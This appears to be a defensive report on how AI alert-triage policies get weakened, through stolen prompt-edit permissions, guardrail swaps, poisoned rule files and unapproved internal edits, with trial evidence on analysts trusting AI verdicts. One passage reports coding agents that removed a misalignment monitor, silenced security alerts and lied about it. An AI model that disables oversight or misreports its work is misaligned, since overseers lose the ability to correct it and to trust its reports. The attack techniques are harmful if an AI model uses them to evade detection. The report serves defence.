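Guardrails block or mask things such as toxic content, attempted prompt injection and personal data, but they don't estimate whether an alert is an attack, so their thresholds differ from escalation thresholds. Weakening a guardrail would not directly lower any rating, but it would give instructions hidden in a log a better chance of reaching the model. Tightening one could hide evidence from the model, such as the sender's address in a phishing case if the filter removes email addresses. The flow condition is the closest match to an escalation threshold, because a triage tool built as a Bedrock flow could use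 one to decide whether an alert goes to a person.

Permission to edit the stored prompt is enough because, when an alert arrives, the application fetches the prompt by its identifier, adds the alert and sends both to the model. Amazon's access controls check whether an account may edit the prompt but do not assess the new wording. The application's code stays the same, so nobody has to rebuild or redeploy it, and any tests that run only when engineers release new code will not run. Trend Micro, another security company, also warns that an account with this one permission can alter a model's behaviour across workflows.

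On 28 November 2025, the cloud security company Sysdig observed an attacker gain administrator rights on Amazon's cloud in less than ten minutes, starting with credentials left in public storage. The attacker then used the victim's access to run models on Bedrock. This is a different abuse from rewriting the victim's prompts, but an administrator could normally do either.

### Drafts and live versions

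Shparaga writes that switching a prompt to a poisoned version "immediately" subverts every agent or flow that calls it. Documentation from Amazon Web Services (AWS) shows that this depends on how the customer has set up the application. According to *UpdatePrompt*, an edit changes only the draft of a prompt. *Deploy a prompt to your application using versions in Prompt management* tells customers to create a numbered version for live use, which *CreatePromptVersion* describes as a "static snapshot".

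Suppose a triage tool uses version 7 of its prompt. To affect the tool, an attacker who edits the draft must also save it as version 8 and make the tool use that version. If the number 7 is written into the tool's code, switching versions requires a new release, so the attacker can no longer avoid redeployment. If the number is in an editable setting, the attacker can switch versions by editing that setting. If the engineers left the tool running on the draft, perhaps because they were still adjusting the prompt, the attacker's first edit affects the next alert.

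Agents have a similar intermediate step. The security software company Elastic describes it in *AWS Bedrock Agent or Action Group Manipulation*, a published rule for detecting such changes. Someone who edits an agent's instructions has to issue a "prepare" command before the new configuration can go live, and may also have to redirect an alias, the label that determines which version of the agent receives requests. An attacker may therefore need two or three permissions instead of one, though the engineer who maintains an agent would probably have them all.

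Guardrails have drafts and versions too, but their permissions are coarser. According to AWS's *Deploy your guardrail*, an access policy that applies to a guardrail applies to all its versions. A SOC therefore can't use such a policy to give its engineers access to the draft while restricting access to only the live version.

### Replacing a guardrail without editing it

At the Troopers security conference on 24 June 2026, Maya Parizer and Tal Peleg, researchers at the data-security company Varonis, presented a way to bypass a guardrail without changing it. *Novel Bedrock Attack Techniques* (Parizer and Peleg, 2026) shows that overly broad guardrail policies can let someone bring in a guardrail from any account in the same AWS organisation. Large companies often keep development and production in separate accounts within one organisation, with looser controls on the development side. A permissive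 guardrail from the development account can then replace the strict one in production.

The technique does not edit the production guardrail, so monitoring only for such edits would not detect it. Parizer and Peleg recommend using access policies to require specific, named guardrails in production. According to the TROOPERS conference abstract, *Novel attack techniques targeting the underlying infrastructure of Bedrock applications* (2026), the talk would show how attackers "are already exploiting" weak Bedrock security, but the slides identify no real victim. They support the claim that the technique works but don't show how often anyone has used it.

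### What Amazon's logs record

A prompt edit made through Bedrock leaves a much better record than CodeWall's claim suggests. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* describes CloudTrail, a logging service that is active as soon as a customer opens an account. By default, it records changes to Bedrock's configuration, along with the identity of the account that made the request, the time and the internet address. Customers can look up recent events without any setup, but they have to create a "trail" to keep a continuing record.

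CloudTrail records each use of a managed prompt or guardrail only if customers turn on those records and pay extra for them. Without them, a SOC could find out when someone edited a prompt but might struggle to tell which alerts the model rated using the edited version, especially if several versions were in use. The guardrail records would also help detect the Varonis technique because they identify each guardrail applied to a request and the account that owns it, so a guardrail owned by the development account would stand out in production.

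These logs cover actions taken through AWS. If a company uses Bedrock's models but keeps its prompts in its own database, as McKinsey did with Lilli, changing a row in that database does not call Bedrock, so it creates no Bedrock configuration event. The company then has to rely on the database's audit log.

Someone also has to search the records. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, can flag a user who signs in from a new location and removes guardrails, if the customer has enabled it. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* raises an alert for guardrail deletions and for every successful update. Despite its name, the rule does not distinguish weaker settings from stronger ones, so an analyst has to read the change. *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Updated* (Pedrinazzi, 2026) is a similar rule in a format that many security products can use, though its status is still "experimental".

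Neither of Elastic's two rules detects edits to managed prompts or flow conditions. CloudTrail would record those edits, but a SOC that had installed only these rules would receive no alert. This is a problem for triage, where the wording of a prompt and the condition for escalating an alert matter more than a filter for toxic language.

### If a triage tool stored its policy this way

None of this research tested a security product, so the following example is an inference. Suppose a SOC's triage tool keeps its system prompt in a database row, and one of the tool's web interfaces has a flaw like Lilli's. An outsider could add the business-travel exception for the payroll clerk and then start using the clerk's account. The tool would apply the exception to the next alert without a new release. If the outsider restored the old text a week later, the current prompt would match the approved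 one, and only the logs or a backup from that week could show the change.

On Bedrock, the intruder would need an account with permission to edit the prompt and, if the tool uses a fixed version, permission to change that version. CloudTrail would record each step, but an intruder using an engineer's stolen account would appear in the log as that engineer, and engineers often change prompts. Elastic's guidance lists planned tuning by developers as a source of false alarms for its rule on agent changes and advises analysts to look for a matching change ticket.

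Elastic's rule on agent changes produces an ordinary medium-severity alert. If a SOC sends such alerts to its AI system, the model would assess a warning about a change to its instructions while following the changed instructions. An intruder could write the exception to cover configuration changes by the stolen account as well as the payroll clerk's sign-ins, and the system might then close the one alert that reported the edit. To avoid this, a SOC would have to send alerts about its triage policy directly to a person.

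## Incidents involving third-party rules and internal changes

An attacker can sometimes change an organisation's instructions without breaking into a prompt store, because many organisations copy instructions from outside and their own staff edit the rest. The best-documented attacks on copied instructions involve AI coding assistants, which follow standing instructions in text files kept alongside the code.

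### Rule files for coding assistants

A rule file describes a project's coding standards and structure, and an AI coding assistant reads it before writing or changing code. Programmers share these files through company repositories, public directories, forums and starter templates. Once a file is in a project, it affects everyone who uses an assistant there, and people who copy the project usually copy the file too.

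In March 2025 the security company Pillar Security demonstrated how an attacker could abuse a rule file. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a file that looked like ordinary advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible Unicode characters, which a model can read but a person can't see. When the researchers asked Cursor, an AI code editor, for a simple web page, it produced one that loaded a script from an outside site, and its reply didn't mention the script. They demonstrated the same attack on GitHub Copilot.

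The hidden text also did not appear on the GitHub page where a project's maintainers approve proposed changes, so even a careful reviewer could have accepted the file. Pillar showed that the attack could work on both products but did not measure how often it succeeded.

Cursor replied that the risk was the users' responsibility and did not change its position after Pillar sent more detail. GitHub at first gave a similar answer, but on 1 May 2025 it added a warning to its website for files that contain hidden Unicode text. That warning would help a SOC that takes its rules from GitHub, but only against hidden characters. A rule that lowers ratings can be written entirely in visible text. For example, a reviewer could read an instruction to treat travelling employees' sign-ins as routine and approve it.

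### Tampered instructions in an official release

In July 2025, Amazon distributed tampered instructions to customers through the Visual Studio Code editor extension for its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reported that a hacker had added a prompt directing the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources.

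SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that someone who claimed responsibility said they had proposed a change to the extension's public repository on 13 July and had then received administrator credentials. Amazon released version 1.84.0, which contained the prompt, on 17 July.

In a security bulletin, AWS (2025) confirmed that an intruder had used an access token to add malicious code, which went into a release automatically. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. The company revoked the credentials, removed the code and issued version 1.85.0.

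By AWS's account, customers received the tampered instructions but suffered no harm. The code had already passed through the release process and failed only because the attacker made a mistake. The attacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage. Hackers have reason to boast, but someone able to ship broken code to every customer could presumably have shipped working code. Even then, the damage would have depended on whether the assistant obeyed the prompt.

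The Amazon case is a closer match than Pillar's demonstration for a SOC that relies on outside suppliers, because Amazon's customers were simply installing an update from the product's maker. An instruction to delete files is easy to notice once it works, but one that made a triage assistant more lenient could remain in use for months.

### A worm that edits assistants' settings

By July 2026 malware was changing the settings of AI assistants on programmers' computers. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) analyses Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python components. After a programmer installs an infected component, the worm searches the computer for the settings of specific AI tools, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor.

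Some of these tools let users list commands to run at the start of each session. The worm adds a command that starts the malware and leaves the existing ones unchanged, so the assistant works as before. Other tools use rule files, in which the worm writes an instruction for the model to run the malware without telling the user. The malware steals credentials and spreads to every repository that the programmer's GitHub access token can reach.

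The start-up command works whatever the model does, but the text in the rule files works only if the model obeys it. In July MITRE still rated poisoned instructions as only "demonstrated". Tenable found such instructions in real malware, so attackers are now at least trying them. Tenable's evidence comes from the malware itself, so it shows what the worm writes into the files but not how often an assistant obeyed it.

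One infected component also contained a request for help with weapons of mass destruction, intended to make AI systems that screen software for malware refuse to process the file. If a SOC's rule for closing alerts treats a missing verdict as "nothing found", the refusal closes the alert. Tenable advises treating a refusal as suspicious and sending the file for analysis without AI.

### Detection rules and agent skills

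Third-party detection rules and agent skills are the closest equivalents in a SOC to a programmer's rule files. A skill is a set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent loads for a particular task. Detection rules and skills differ in how an attacker could tamper with them and how a SOC would notice.

| | Detection rules | Agent skills |
|---|---|---|
| Usual publishers | Security vendors, community projects, individual researchers | AI and security vendors, individual contributors |
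| How updates arrive | Automatically with a vendor's product, or when an engineer copies a new version | From a marketplace or repository, or by copying |
| How the text works | Software applies a query or pattern exactly as written | A model interprets the instructions |
| Likely effect of a lenient edit | No alert at all | An alert with a lowered rating |
| Replaying old events as a test | Gives the same result every time | May give different results from run to run |

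Attackers have broken into the repositories of security tools. StepSecurity, which sells protection for automated software builds, described a bot that searched public repositories for weaknesses and exploited them without human help. Its targets included Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, and an infrastructure scanner from the monitoring company Datadog. The bot fully compromised Trivy's repository, and its own log listed five successful sessions in two days.

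The bot used a different technique on each target to run the same program. It was therefore targeting the computers that build the software. StepSecurity's account concerns the tools rather than their rules, but an attacker with full control of a scanner's repository could also change what the scanner looks for.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, which makes software that detects attacks on individual computers, unknowingly released a faulty update to the content its Windows software uses to recognise attacks. The update spread quickly and, by Microsoft's estimate, crashed about 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike's own review found that a bug in its checking software had let the update through. Customers could delay new versions of the main program but not this kind of content.

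Customers noticed CrowdStrike's faulty update because their computers stopped working. An update that made the software overlook one attack technique would have reached the same machines just as quickly, but customers would have had no reason to contact CrowdStrike.

### Exclusions that outlive their reasons

An organisation can also weaken its own defences by adding exclusions, which make a security tool skip certain files or programs, usually because scanning them slows something down or causes errors. For years Microsoft recommended a list of antivirus exclusions for Exchange, its email server. In February 2023 it told customers to remove two folders and two programs from the list, saying that these exclusions were no longer needed and could hide web shells, small programs through which an intruder controls a server.

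A customer who had followed the original advice had done nothing wrong. The exclusion stayed the same while attackers' methods changed, so a SOC that reviews only recent edits would never look at this kind of exception. Microsoft warned of missed detections but did not say how many intrusions the exclusions had hidden.

False alarms create steady pressure to write more exceptions. Thurner and colleagues interviewed a SOC manager whose model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large encrypted transfers at night. The quickest fix is an exception for such transfers, but it would also cover a thief copying the company's files unless its author limited it to the backup server and its usual destination.

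Companies' own use of AI has added to the pressure. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that alerts related to AI rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Of these, 94.1 per cent were noise and 5.8 per cent were genuine security risks. A team receiving so many more alerts, nearly all of them noise, might well want to suppress the whole category.

The earlier arithmetic gives a way to check that decision. Out of 1,000 such alerts, 58 are genuine and about 941 are noise. If a needless escalation does 1 unit of harm and a missed risk does C, suppressing all the alerts does 58C units of harm and escalating them all does 941. Suppression is better only when C is below 941/58, or about 16. At the earlier figure of 99, suppression would do 5,742 units of harm, about six times as much as escalation. A "genuine risk" could be much milder than an intrusion,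 such as an employee using an unapproved chatbot, so 99 may be too high for many of these alerts, which is a reason to separate the mild cases from the serious ones before suppressing anything.

Tuning can make a system look better while it misses more real problems. The design company Figma uses AI agents to check code as engineers write it, review proposed changes and audit existing code. According to the security newsletter tl;dr sec, all three tasks rely on one shared policy of 68 precedents. Figma's engineers hand-labelled false positives from eight weeks of proposed changes, which raised precision, the share of reported problems that are real, from 15 to 80 per cent.

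Precision does not measure how many problems the agents miss. Figma's engineers then added another pass that increased recall, the share of real problems found, by roughly 30 per cent, so the agents had been missing some. The earlier tuning may not have caused those misses, but a SOC that tuned its triage policy the same way and stopped there would see only the improvement in precision.

### Vague and conflicting instructions

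Some policies are faulty when they are first written. *Internal Prompt Authoring Risk* (2026), a document from a project on prompt security, lists five common faults in prompts written by an organisation's own staff. Its examples are invented and set in insurance, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does. Of the five faults, conflicting instructions and vague wording are the most likely to affect alert ratings.

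In one example, an insurer's lawyers add a rule that the assistant must not disclose unconfirmed claim amounts. The customer service team later adds a rule that it should give a range when a customer keeps asking. Each rule makes sense alone, but when a customer persists, both apply and the assistant can follow only one.

A triage prompt could develop the same fault. One team might add an instruction to escalate any sign-in from a hosting provider, and another might add one to close sign-ins by employees listed as travelling. If the payroll clerk is on the travel list, both instructions would apply to the suspicious sign-in. A test would find the conflict only if it included a travelling employee who signed in from a hosting provider.

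Vague wording leaves the model to decide when a rule applies. In another example, an insurance assistant must not recommend repair shops "under normal circumstances", and a customer gets around the rule by describing an emergency. A triage rule that "normally" requires escalation would leave the model similar discretion. It would probably also make cover stories like those in Canale's tests more effective, though nobody appears to have tested such stories against a rule worded this way.

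### Prompt edits that bypassed approval

The clearest public example of an unauthorised change to a live prompt comes from outside security. On 14 May 2025, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers users on the social network X, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions.

xAI gave its account in a post on X the next day. At about 3.15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had changed the prompt without authorisation so that Grok would give a particular response on a political topic. The company had a review process for prompt changes, but the person had circumvented it. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing the prompt without review and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. The statement did not name the person or explain how they had got past the review.

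Only xAI can confirm how the change happened. One edit altered a widely used system's answers in many unrelated conversations, without any user causing it. People noticed within hours because the replies were public on X and plainly off topic. A wrongly closed alert in an AI triage system could be harder to notice, because the verdict would look like all the others and perhaps nobody would read it.

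That February, users had found a narrower edit to Grok's prompt, an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had added it without approval, thinking it would help. Like a scoped exception, the instruction affected only answers that involved those two people. Users found it by getting Grok to reveal its instructions, which the owner of a closed alert would have no reason to do.

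*OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor* (Kovacs, 2026) reports two more recent incidents, both inside OpenAI, in which AI coding agents made unapproved changes that weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaving AI. The agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission. One later gave a false answer when asked about the monitor it had removed. OpenAI disclosed the incidents itself in a blog post, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

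These incidents come closer than Grok's to the problem of lowered ratings because the changes affected warnings to a security team, although no outsider was involved and the monitoring was not an alert-triage policy. They also show that a coding agent can act as a careless administrator. A SOC that lets coding agents maintain its detection rules or triage prompts could lose a safeguard by telling one to tidy up the code. Since one agent gave a false account of what it had done, an investigator would need to check the change history instead of relying on the agent's explanation.

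### What SOC practitioners reported

Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 people, whose answers give some idea of the configuration mistakes that practitioners know about. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, three "red teamers" (who test defences by attacking them) and six managers or heads of security. Fifteen worked in their own organisation's SOC and ten worked for companies that run SOCs for others. The researchers accepted only people with hands-on experience of language models. They recruited ten participants through professional contacts, nine through LinkedIn and six through other participants.

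The interviews lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses for language models, drew an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks chosen by the researchers: false output, bias, declining performance, over-reliance and data leaks. Two researchers coded every transcript independently, and the last few interviews produced no substantially new themes.

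Most of the remarks about misconfiguration concerned exposed data. One red teamer had found a badly configured Copilot that gave access to all employees' salaries. A head of security worried that companies might leave their OpenAI accounts open, as others had left cloud storage unprotected. A security engineer complained more broadly that many customers had bought security products that were poorly configured, did not work together or had never been deployed.

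None of these remarks describes a setting that led a model to under-rate an alert. That doesn't show that such settings are rare, because none of the five risks was about changed policy and most participants still preferred AI to assist with triage rather than automate it. One exception was a company with more than 150,000 employees, whose SOC already used a language model to triage "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account signs in from distant places within an implausibly short time. A mistaken travel exception would harm the triage of these alerts.

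One manager predicted that policy would change in practice without anyone editing it. People would start to trust the model, skip a review because it was easier, and then skip it again, until the model was making the decisions without anyone noticing. The written rule would still require a person to confirm each verdict, but the model's verdict alone would close the alert. An auditor who compared the current settings with the approved ones would find no difference.

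Most participants wanted language models to lean towards false positives. That preference affects ratings only if someone writes it into a prompt or threshold. Participants often recommended safeguards they did not have in place. One analyst cited the principle that at least two people should approve a response playbook before its release, and a SOC could apply it to triage prompts too.

The participants were volunteers, mostly from Western Europe, who had already used the technology and may have been reluctant to admit their own lapses. Their views are better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how often their systems go wrong.

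### Why no reports is weak evidence

No news report from September to early December 2026 appears to describe an attacker changing an AI triage tool's policy to hide an intrusion. The closest case, OpenAI's, involved no attacker. Intruders would know the idea, because malware has long added its own folder to the list of places that antivirus software skips.

An attack on a triage policy becomes public only if the victim discovers the intrusion, traces the missed alert to the changed policy, and then publishes that finding. If, for illustration, the chances of these steps are 30, 30 and 20 per cent, the chance that any one attack becomes public is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8 per cent. The chance that n such attacks would produce no reports is then (1 − 0.018)ⁿ, which is still about one half when n is 38. With these figures, an absence of reports would be compatible with dozens of attacks.

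People rarely reopen a case that their tools have marked as resolved. The Hacker News' *AI Decision Models and Their Impact on AI SOC Platforms* (2026) cites live scans in which 51 per cent of infected devices were already marked "mitigated" in their security software. That figure concerns conventional security software, not language models, but it suggests how often such a status can be wrong.

Even if the victim finds the intrusion, an investigator may attribute the missed alert to ordinary model error, since untampered models also miss attacks, and never compare the prompt with an earlier version. The intruder may also have restored the original text by then. A company that works out what happened may report a stolen account but leave out the change to the triage prompt, especially if it still uses the same product.

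The attacks may also be rare. An intruder with a stolen administrator account can often turn off logging or create new accounts, and may see no need to learn how a particular triage prompt works. Until recently, fewer systems were worth attacking this way. If an intruder altered a customer's triage policy in November 2026, the month Perception became generally available, the customer might not find out until well into 2027.

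## Trials of analysts reviewing AI verdicts

If someone changes a triage policy unnoticed, an analyst who reviews the verdicts may still catch threats that the AI system has wrongly marked harmless. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), who works for Microsoft, tested how often analysts do so with the phishing version of the company's triage agent.

### The phishing triage trial

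Bono recruited 167 security analysts from outside Microsoft and asked each to classify 25 emails as malicious or not. The 52 analysts in the control group received their emails in random order, with no mention of AI. For the 56 in the "aware" group, the emails that the agent had marked malicious came first, and the analysts saw its verdicts and could read its explanations. The 59 in the "blind" group received their emails in the same order as the aware group but saw no verdicts and did not know that an agent had sorted them.

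The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono created errors for the analysts to find. To make a false negative, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached a generic explanation from a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 email. Each analyst's queue contained one false negative, one false positive, and 23 emails with correct verdicts, four of them malicious.

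Bono told the aware group that about 80 per cent of the agent's malicious verdicts and 95 per cent of its harmless verdicts were correct. These were the agent's actual rates on the queue (4 of 5 and 19 of 20). Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

| Type of email | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
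|---|---|---|---|
| Threat marked malicious: analyst agreed | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
| Harmless email marked harmless: analyst agreed | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| Harmless email marked malicious: analyst missed the error | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| Threat marked harmless: analyst missed the threat | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group never saw a verdict, so its figures measure how often analysts reached the same answer on their own. There was one false negative per analyst, so the last row corresponds to about 26 of 56 aware analysts and 9 of 52 controls. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is 12 to 46 percentage points, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

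The aware analysts were not significantly more likely to accept a false malicious verdict. They spent 53 per cent more time on each malicious email than the control group, and Bono concludes that they did not accept malicious verdicts without checking them. But the interval for the difference in errors runs from 13 points fewer to 25 points more, so the trial can't rule out a substantial effect there too.

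### Why analysts accept a harmless verdict

Agreeing with the agent was partly a sensible response to the trial's rules. Under the cost rule given earlier, the scoring made it worth calling an email malicious only if the chance of that was at least 1/(1 + 4), or 0.20. Bono had told the aware group that a harmless verdict was wrong about 5 per cent of the time, so an analyst with no other evidence would do best to accept it. In a SOC with the earlier cost ratio of 99, the same 5 per cent chance would justify a closer look. Analysts there might check harmless verdicts more carefully than Bono's participants did, if their managers gave them time.

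Automation researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance, which *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines as accepting the lack of an alarm as a true reflection of the world. This difference may help explain Bono's results. A malicious verdict comes with suspicious details that an analyst can check, but an analyst who doubts a harmless verdict has to look for evidence that the agent didn't mention.

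The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took more work or when they had a favourable view of AI. The report treats this as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it.

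A medical experiment more closely resembles what might happen after someone changes a policy that analysts have learned to trust. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave correct ratings 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

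Almost every SOC practitioner interviewed by Thurner and colleagues gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. They thought analysts with less expertise trusted suggestions more, and also blamed time pressure, exhaustion and feeling less personally responsible when a machine contributes to the decision. A few admitted they did not always check a model's output. In Bono's trial, however, analysts with less than a year's experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the malicious emails than more experienced analysts did. Bono suggests that junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing, so recent practice may matter more than seniority.

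One security engineer told Thurner and colleagues that a model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, which could make people trust it more. Every false negative in Bono's trial came with an explanation, so the results don't show whether the verdict or the explanation misled the analysts.

The order of the emails may also have contributed. In the aware group, the false negative always fell between positions 6 and 25, after all the emails marked malicious, while in the control group it could fall anywhere. On average it came only two and a half places later in the aware group, so tiredness probably explains little of the difference. But analysts who had just worked through a run of threats may have expected the rest to be harmless. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono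 does not report it.

### What the productivity figure measures

Microsoft's claim that the agent finds 6.5 times more threats comes from this trial and refers to threats found per minute of analyst time. The share of all threats that analysts found rose much less, from 79 to 88 per cent.

The combined F1 score rose by 77 per cent. Most of the gain came from precision, which rose from 42 to 100 per cent. The calculation used the agent's perfect record on the original emails and assumed that analysts reviewed only those marked malicious, so they could not raise a false alarm. With the agent's precision and recall both set to 80 per cent, F1 rose by 48 per cent. When the share of malicious emails was also raised from about 12 to 20 per cent, analysts found 3.1 times as many threats per minute.

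The productivity measure also ignores threats that the agent marks harmless. Let π be the share of malicious verdicts that are correct, and α the share of those correct verdicts that the analyst confirms. Let T₁ be the average time spent on a correct malicious verdict and T₀ the time spent on a false one. The number of threats found per minute is then

πα / (πT₁ + (1 − π)T₀).

Suppose a changed policy makes the agent mark as harmless half of the threats and half of the false alarms it used to flag. Analysts would find half as many threats in half the time, so the productivity figure would stay the same. If the change removed a larger share of the false alarms than of the threats, as in the earlier example of a global change, the figure would probably rise.

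### The case for never showing analysts harmless verdicts

In the product's normal procedure, which Bono calls "resolve-benign", the agent closes the emails it judges harmless and analysts review only the rest. The aware group reviewed every email, so Bono calculated the effect of this procedure afterwards by combining the analysts' answers on emails the agent marked malicious with the agent's verdicts on the others. Resolve-benign accounted for 83 per cent of the productivity gain, and the agent's verdicts and explanations accounted for the remaining 17 per cent.

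Bono argues that people add little by reviewing harmless verdicts, because the reviews take time and analysts mostly agree with the agent. The reported times support this if the agent is as accurate as Bono told the analysts it was. The aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one (the paper labels these figures as seconds, but only minutes fit the totals). At those rates, reviewing the 20 emails marked harmless takes about 37 minutes and yields 0.54 threats on average, or one every 69 minutes. Reviewing the five marked malicious takes about 13 minutes and yields 3.5 threats on average, or one in under four minutes.

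The claim about protection is weaker. Aware analysts still caught 54 per cent of the threats wrongly marked harmless, and under resolve-benign they would have caught none. When Bono set the agent's accuracy to 80 per cent, 70 per cent of threats were found under resolve-benign and 79 per cent in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimated the loss at 4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and concluded that the productivity gains did not reduce protection. But a trial of this size could easily miss a real 4-point loss, which would exceed the 3 points Bono gave as an example of an acceptable difference.

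Bono's case also depends on the agent's error rate staying at the measured level. Let m be the share of threats that the agent marks harmless. Aware analysts missed 12 per cent of the threats marked malicious and 46 per cent of those marked harmless. Resolve-benign therefore misses m + 0.12(1 − m) of all threats, while reviewing every verdict misses 0.46m + 0.12(1 − m).

| Threats the agent marks harmless (m) | Missed under resolve-benign | Missed if analysts review everything | Missed by the control group |
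|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 12% | 21% |
| 20% | 30% | 19% | 21% |
| 50% | 56% | 29% | 21% |
| 100% | 100% | 46% | 21% |

On these figures, resolve-benign finds more threats than analysts working without AI only if m is below about 10 per cent. A changed policy could push m well above that without changing the accuracy figure the SOC measured earlier. A malicious scoped exception could raise m to 100 per cent for the emails it covers while barely changing it for the whole queue.

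Bono simulated ordinary errors, not tampering, so applying the trial to a changed policy is an inference. The calculation assumes that analysts would keep trusting verdicts of "harmless" at the same rate. They might become more suspicious after finding a few mistakes, but under resolve-benign they would see none unless the SOC reviewed a sample of closed alerts. An agent following an altered rule would also write its own explanations. These might be more convincing than Bono's borrowed ones because they fit the email better, or they might mention the unfamiliar rule and expose the change.

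The trial covered only phishing emails. Microsoft extends the same procedure to identity and cloud alerts in documentation that refers to "controlled evaluations" of the phishing agent. But an error rate measured on email is weak evidence of how often the agent would wrongly close an alert like the payroll clerk's.

In another randomised study, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry association, and Dropzone AI, which sells an AI analyst, gave 148 participants two alerts to investigate with or without Dropzone's product. Those who used it were 45 per cent faster on one alert and 61 per cent faster on the other. The association's press release also reports accuracy gains of 22 and 29 per cent, but Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) gives scores of 97 against 86 per cent and 85 against 81 per cent, which are gains of only 13 and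 5 per cent. Both alerts had already been escalated for a person to confirm a malicious finding, so the study did not test whether analysts would overrule an AI verdict that wrongly classed an alert as harmless.

### An AI companion in a working SOC

In the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues, a person closed every ticket, unlike under resolve-benign. Six analysts used the assistant on 108 real tickets over about three months. Their final verdict matched the assistant's on 72 tickets. They lowered the assistant's rating on 34 others, including the seven they changed from malicious to benign, and raised it on two.

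The assistant rated 38 tickets benign, and the published counts imply that analysts closed all 38 as benign. The analysts raised two ratings, both from "uncertain". So the study contains no case of an analyst catching a threat that the assistant had rated benign.

There may have been no such threat to catch, but nobody independently rechecked the tickets. If these analysts caught verdicts that wrongly called a threat harmless at the trial's rate of 54 per cent, they would have a 21 per cent chance (0.46²) of missing two out of two. They could therefore have missed one or two attacks and made no corrections, but at that rate they would be unlikely to miss a large number without catching any.

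The analysts did catch other errors. In one ticket, the assistant reported malware as present on a computer when it appeared in the alert only as background. In another, it invented a suspicious web address that looked just like a real search result, which the analyst discovered by asking where the address came from. On 12 tickets, analysts added evidence that the assistant's tools had missed. Banstola and colleagues find this vigilance somewhat reassuring about the risk of overtrust. But the malware and the invented address both made activity look more suspicious than it was, and such errors give an analyst something specific to question.

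### Why the trial and the field study differ

Bono could count the threats that analysts missed because the right answer for every email was known. Banstola and colleagues could count only disagreements between the assistant and the analyst, so a threat that both considered harmless would look like a correct verdict in their data.

The analysts also worked under different conditions. Bono's participants were partly paid for speed and used the agent for one session of about 50 minutes. The university analysts had at least six months' experience in their SOC, put their names to the final reports and chose which tickets to give the assistant, so they may have picked cases they expected it to handle well. The assistant was experimental and had no official approval, and Banstola and colleagues expect this made its users more cautious.

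Analysts were reluctant to rely on text alone, and use of the assistant rose after the researchers added screenshots to its reports from the security tools it had consulted. A screenshot lets an analyst confirm that a search result is genuine, but not that the assistant ran every search it should have. If someone changed the system prompt so that the assistant stopped investigating early, the screenshots in its report would still be genuine.

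Analysts may also become less cautious as they use the assistant more. In the last four weeks, they used it on 47.9 per cent of the SOC's tickets, and one told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Banstola and colleagues leave open how trust would change if managers formally approved the tool.

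## Detecting and preventing lowered ratings

Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial often missed threats wrongly marked harmless, so a SOC needs ways to find lowered ratings that don't depend on someone doubting a verdict. It can compare the instructions and settings in force with the versions it approved, and the system's verdicts with the ones it should give.

A policy check can find an unapproved edit even if the edit affects only one alert a year, but it passes a harmful rule that someone properly approved. A behaviour check can reveal a harmful rule whoever approved it, but only if a test or review includes alerts that the rule affects.

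### Checks on the policy

Seven common controls cover the three routes unevenly.

| Control | Compromised prompt storage | Tampered third-party rules | Misconfigured internal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted write access | Leaves fewer accounts worth stealing | Doesn't reach the supplier's files | Leaves fewer people who can make the mistake |
| Version history | Shows and reverses an edit, unless the intruder bypasses it | Shows what an update changed | Shows and reverses an edit |
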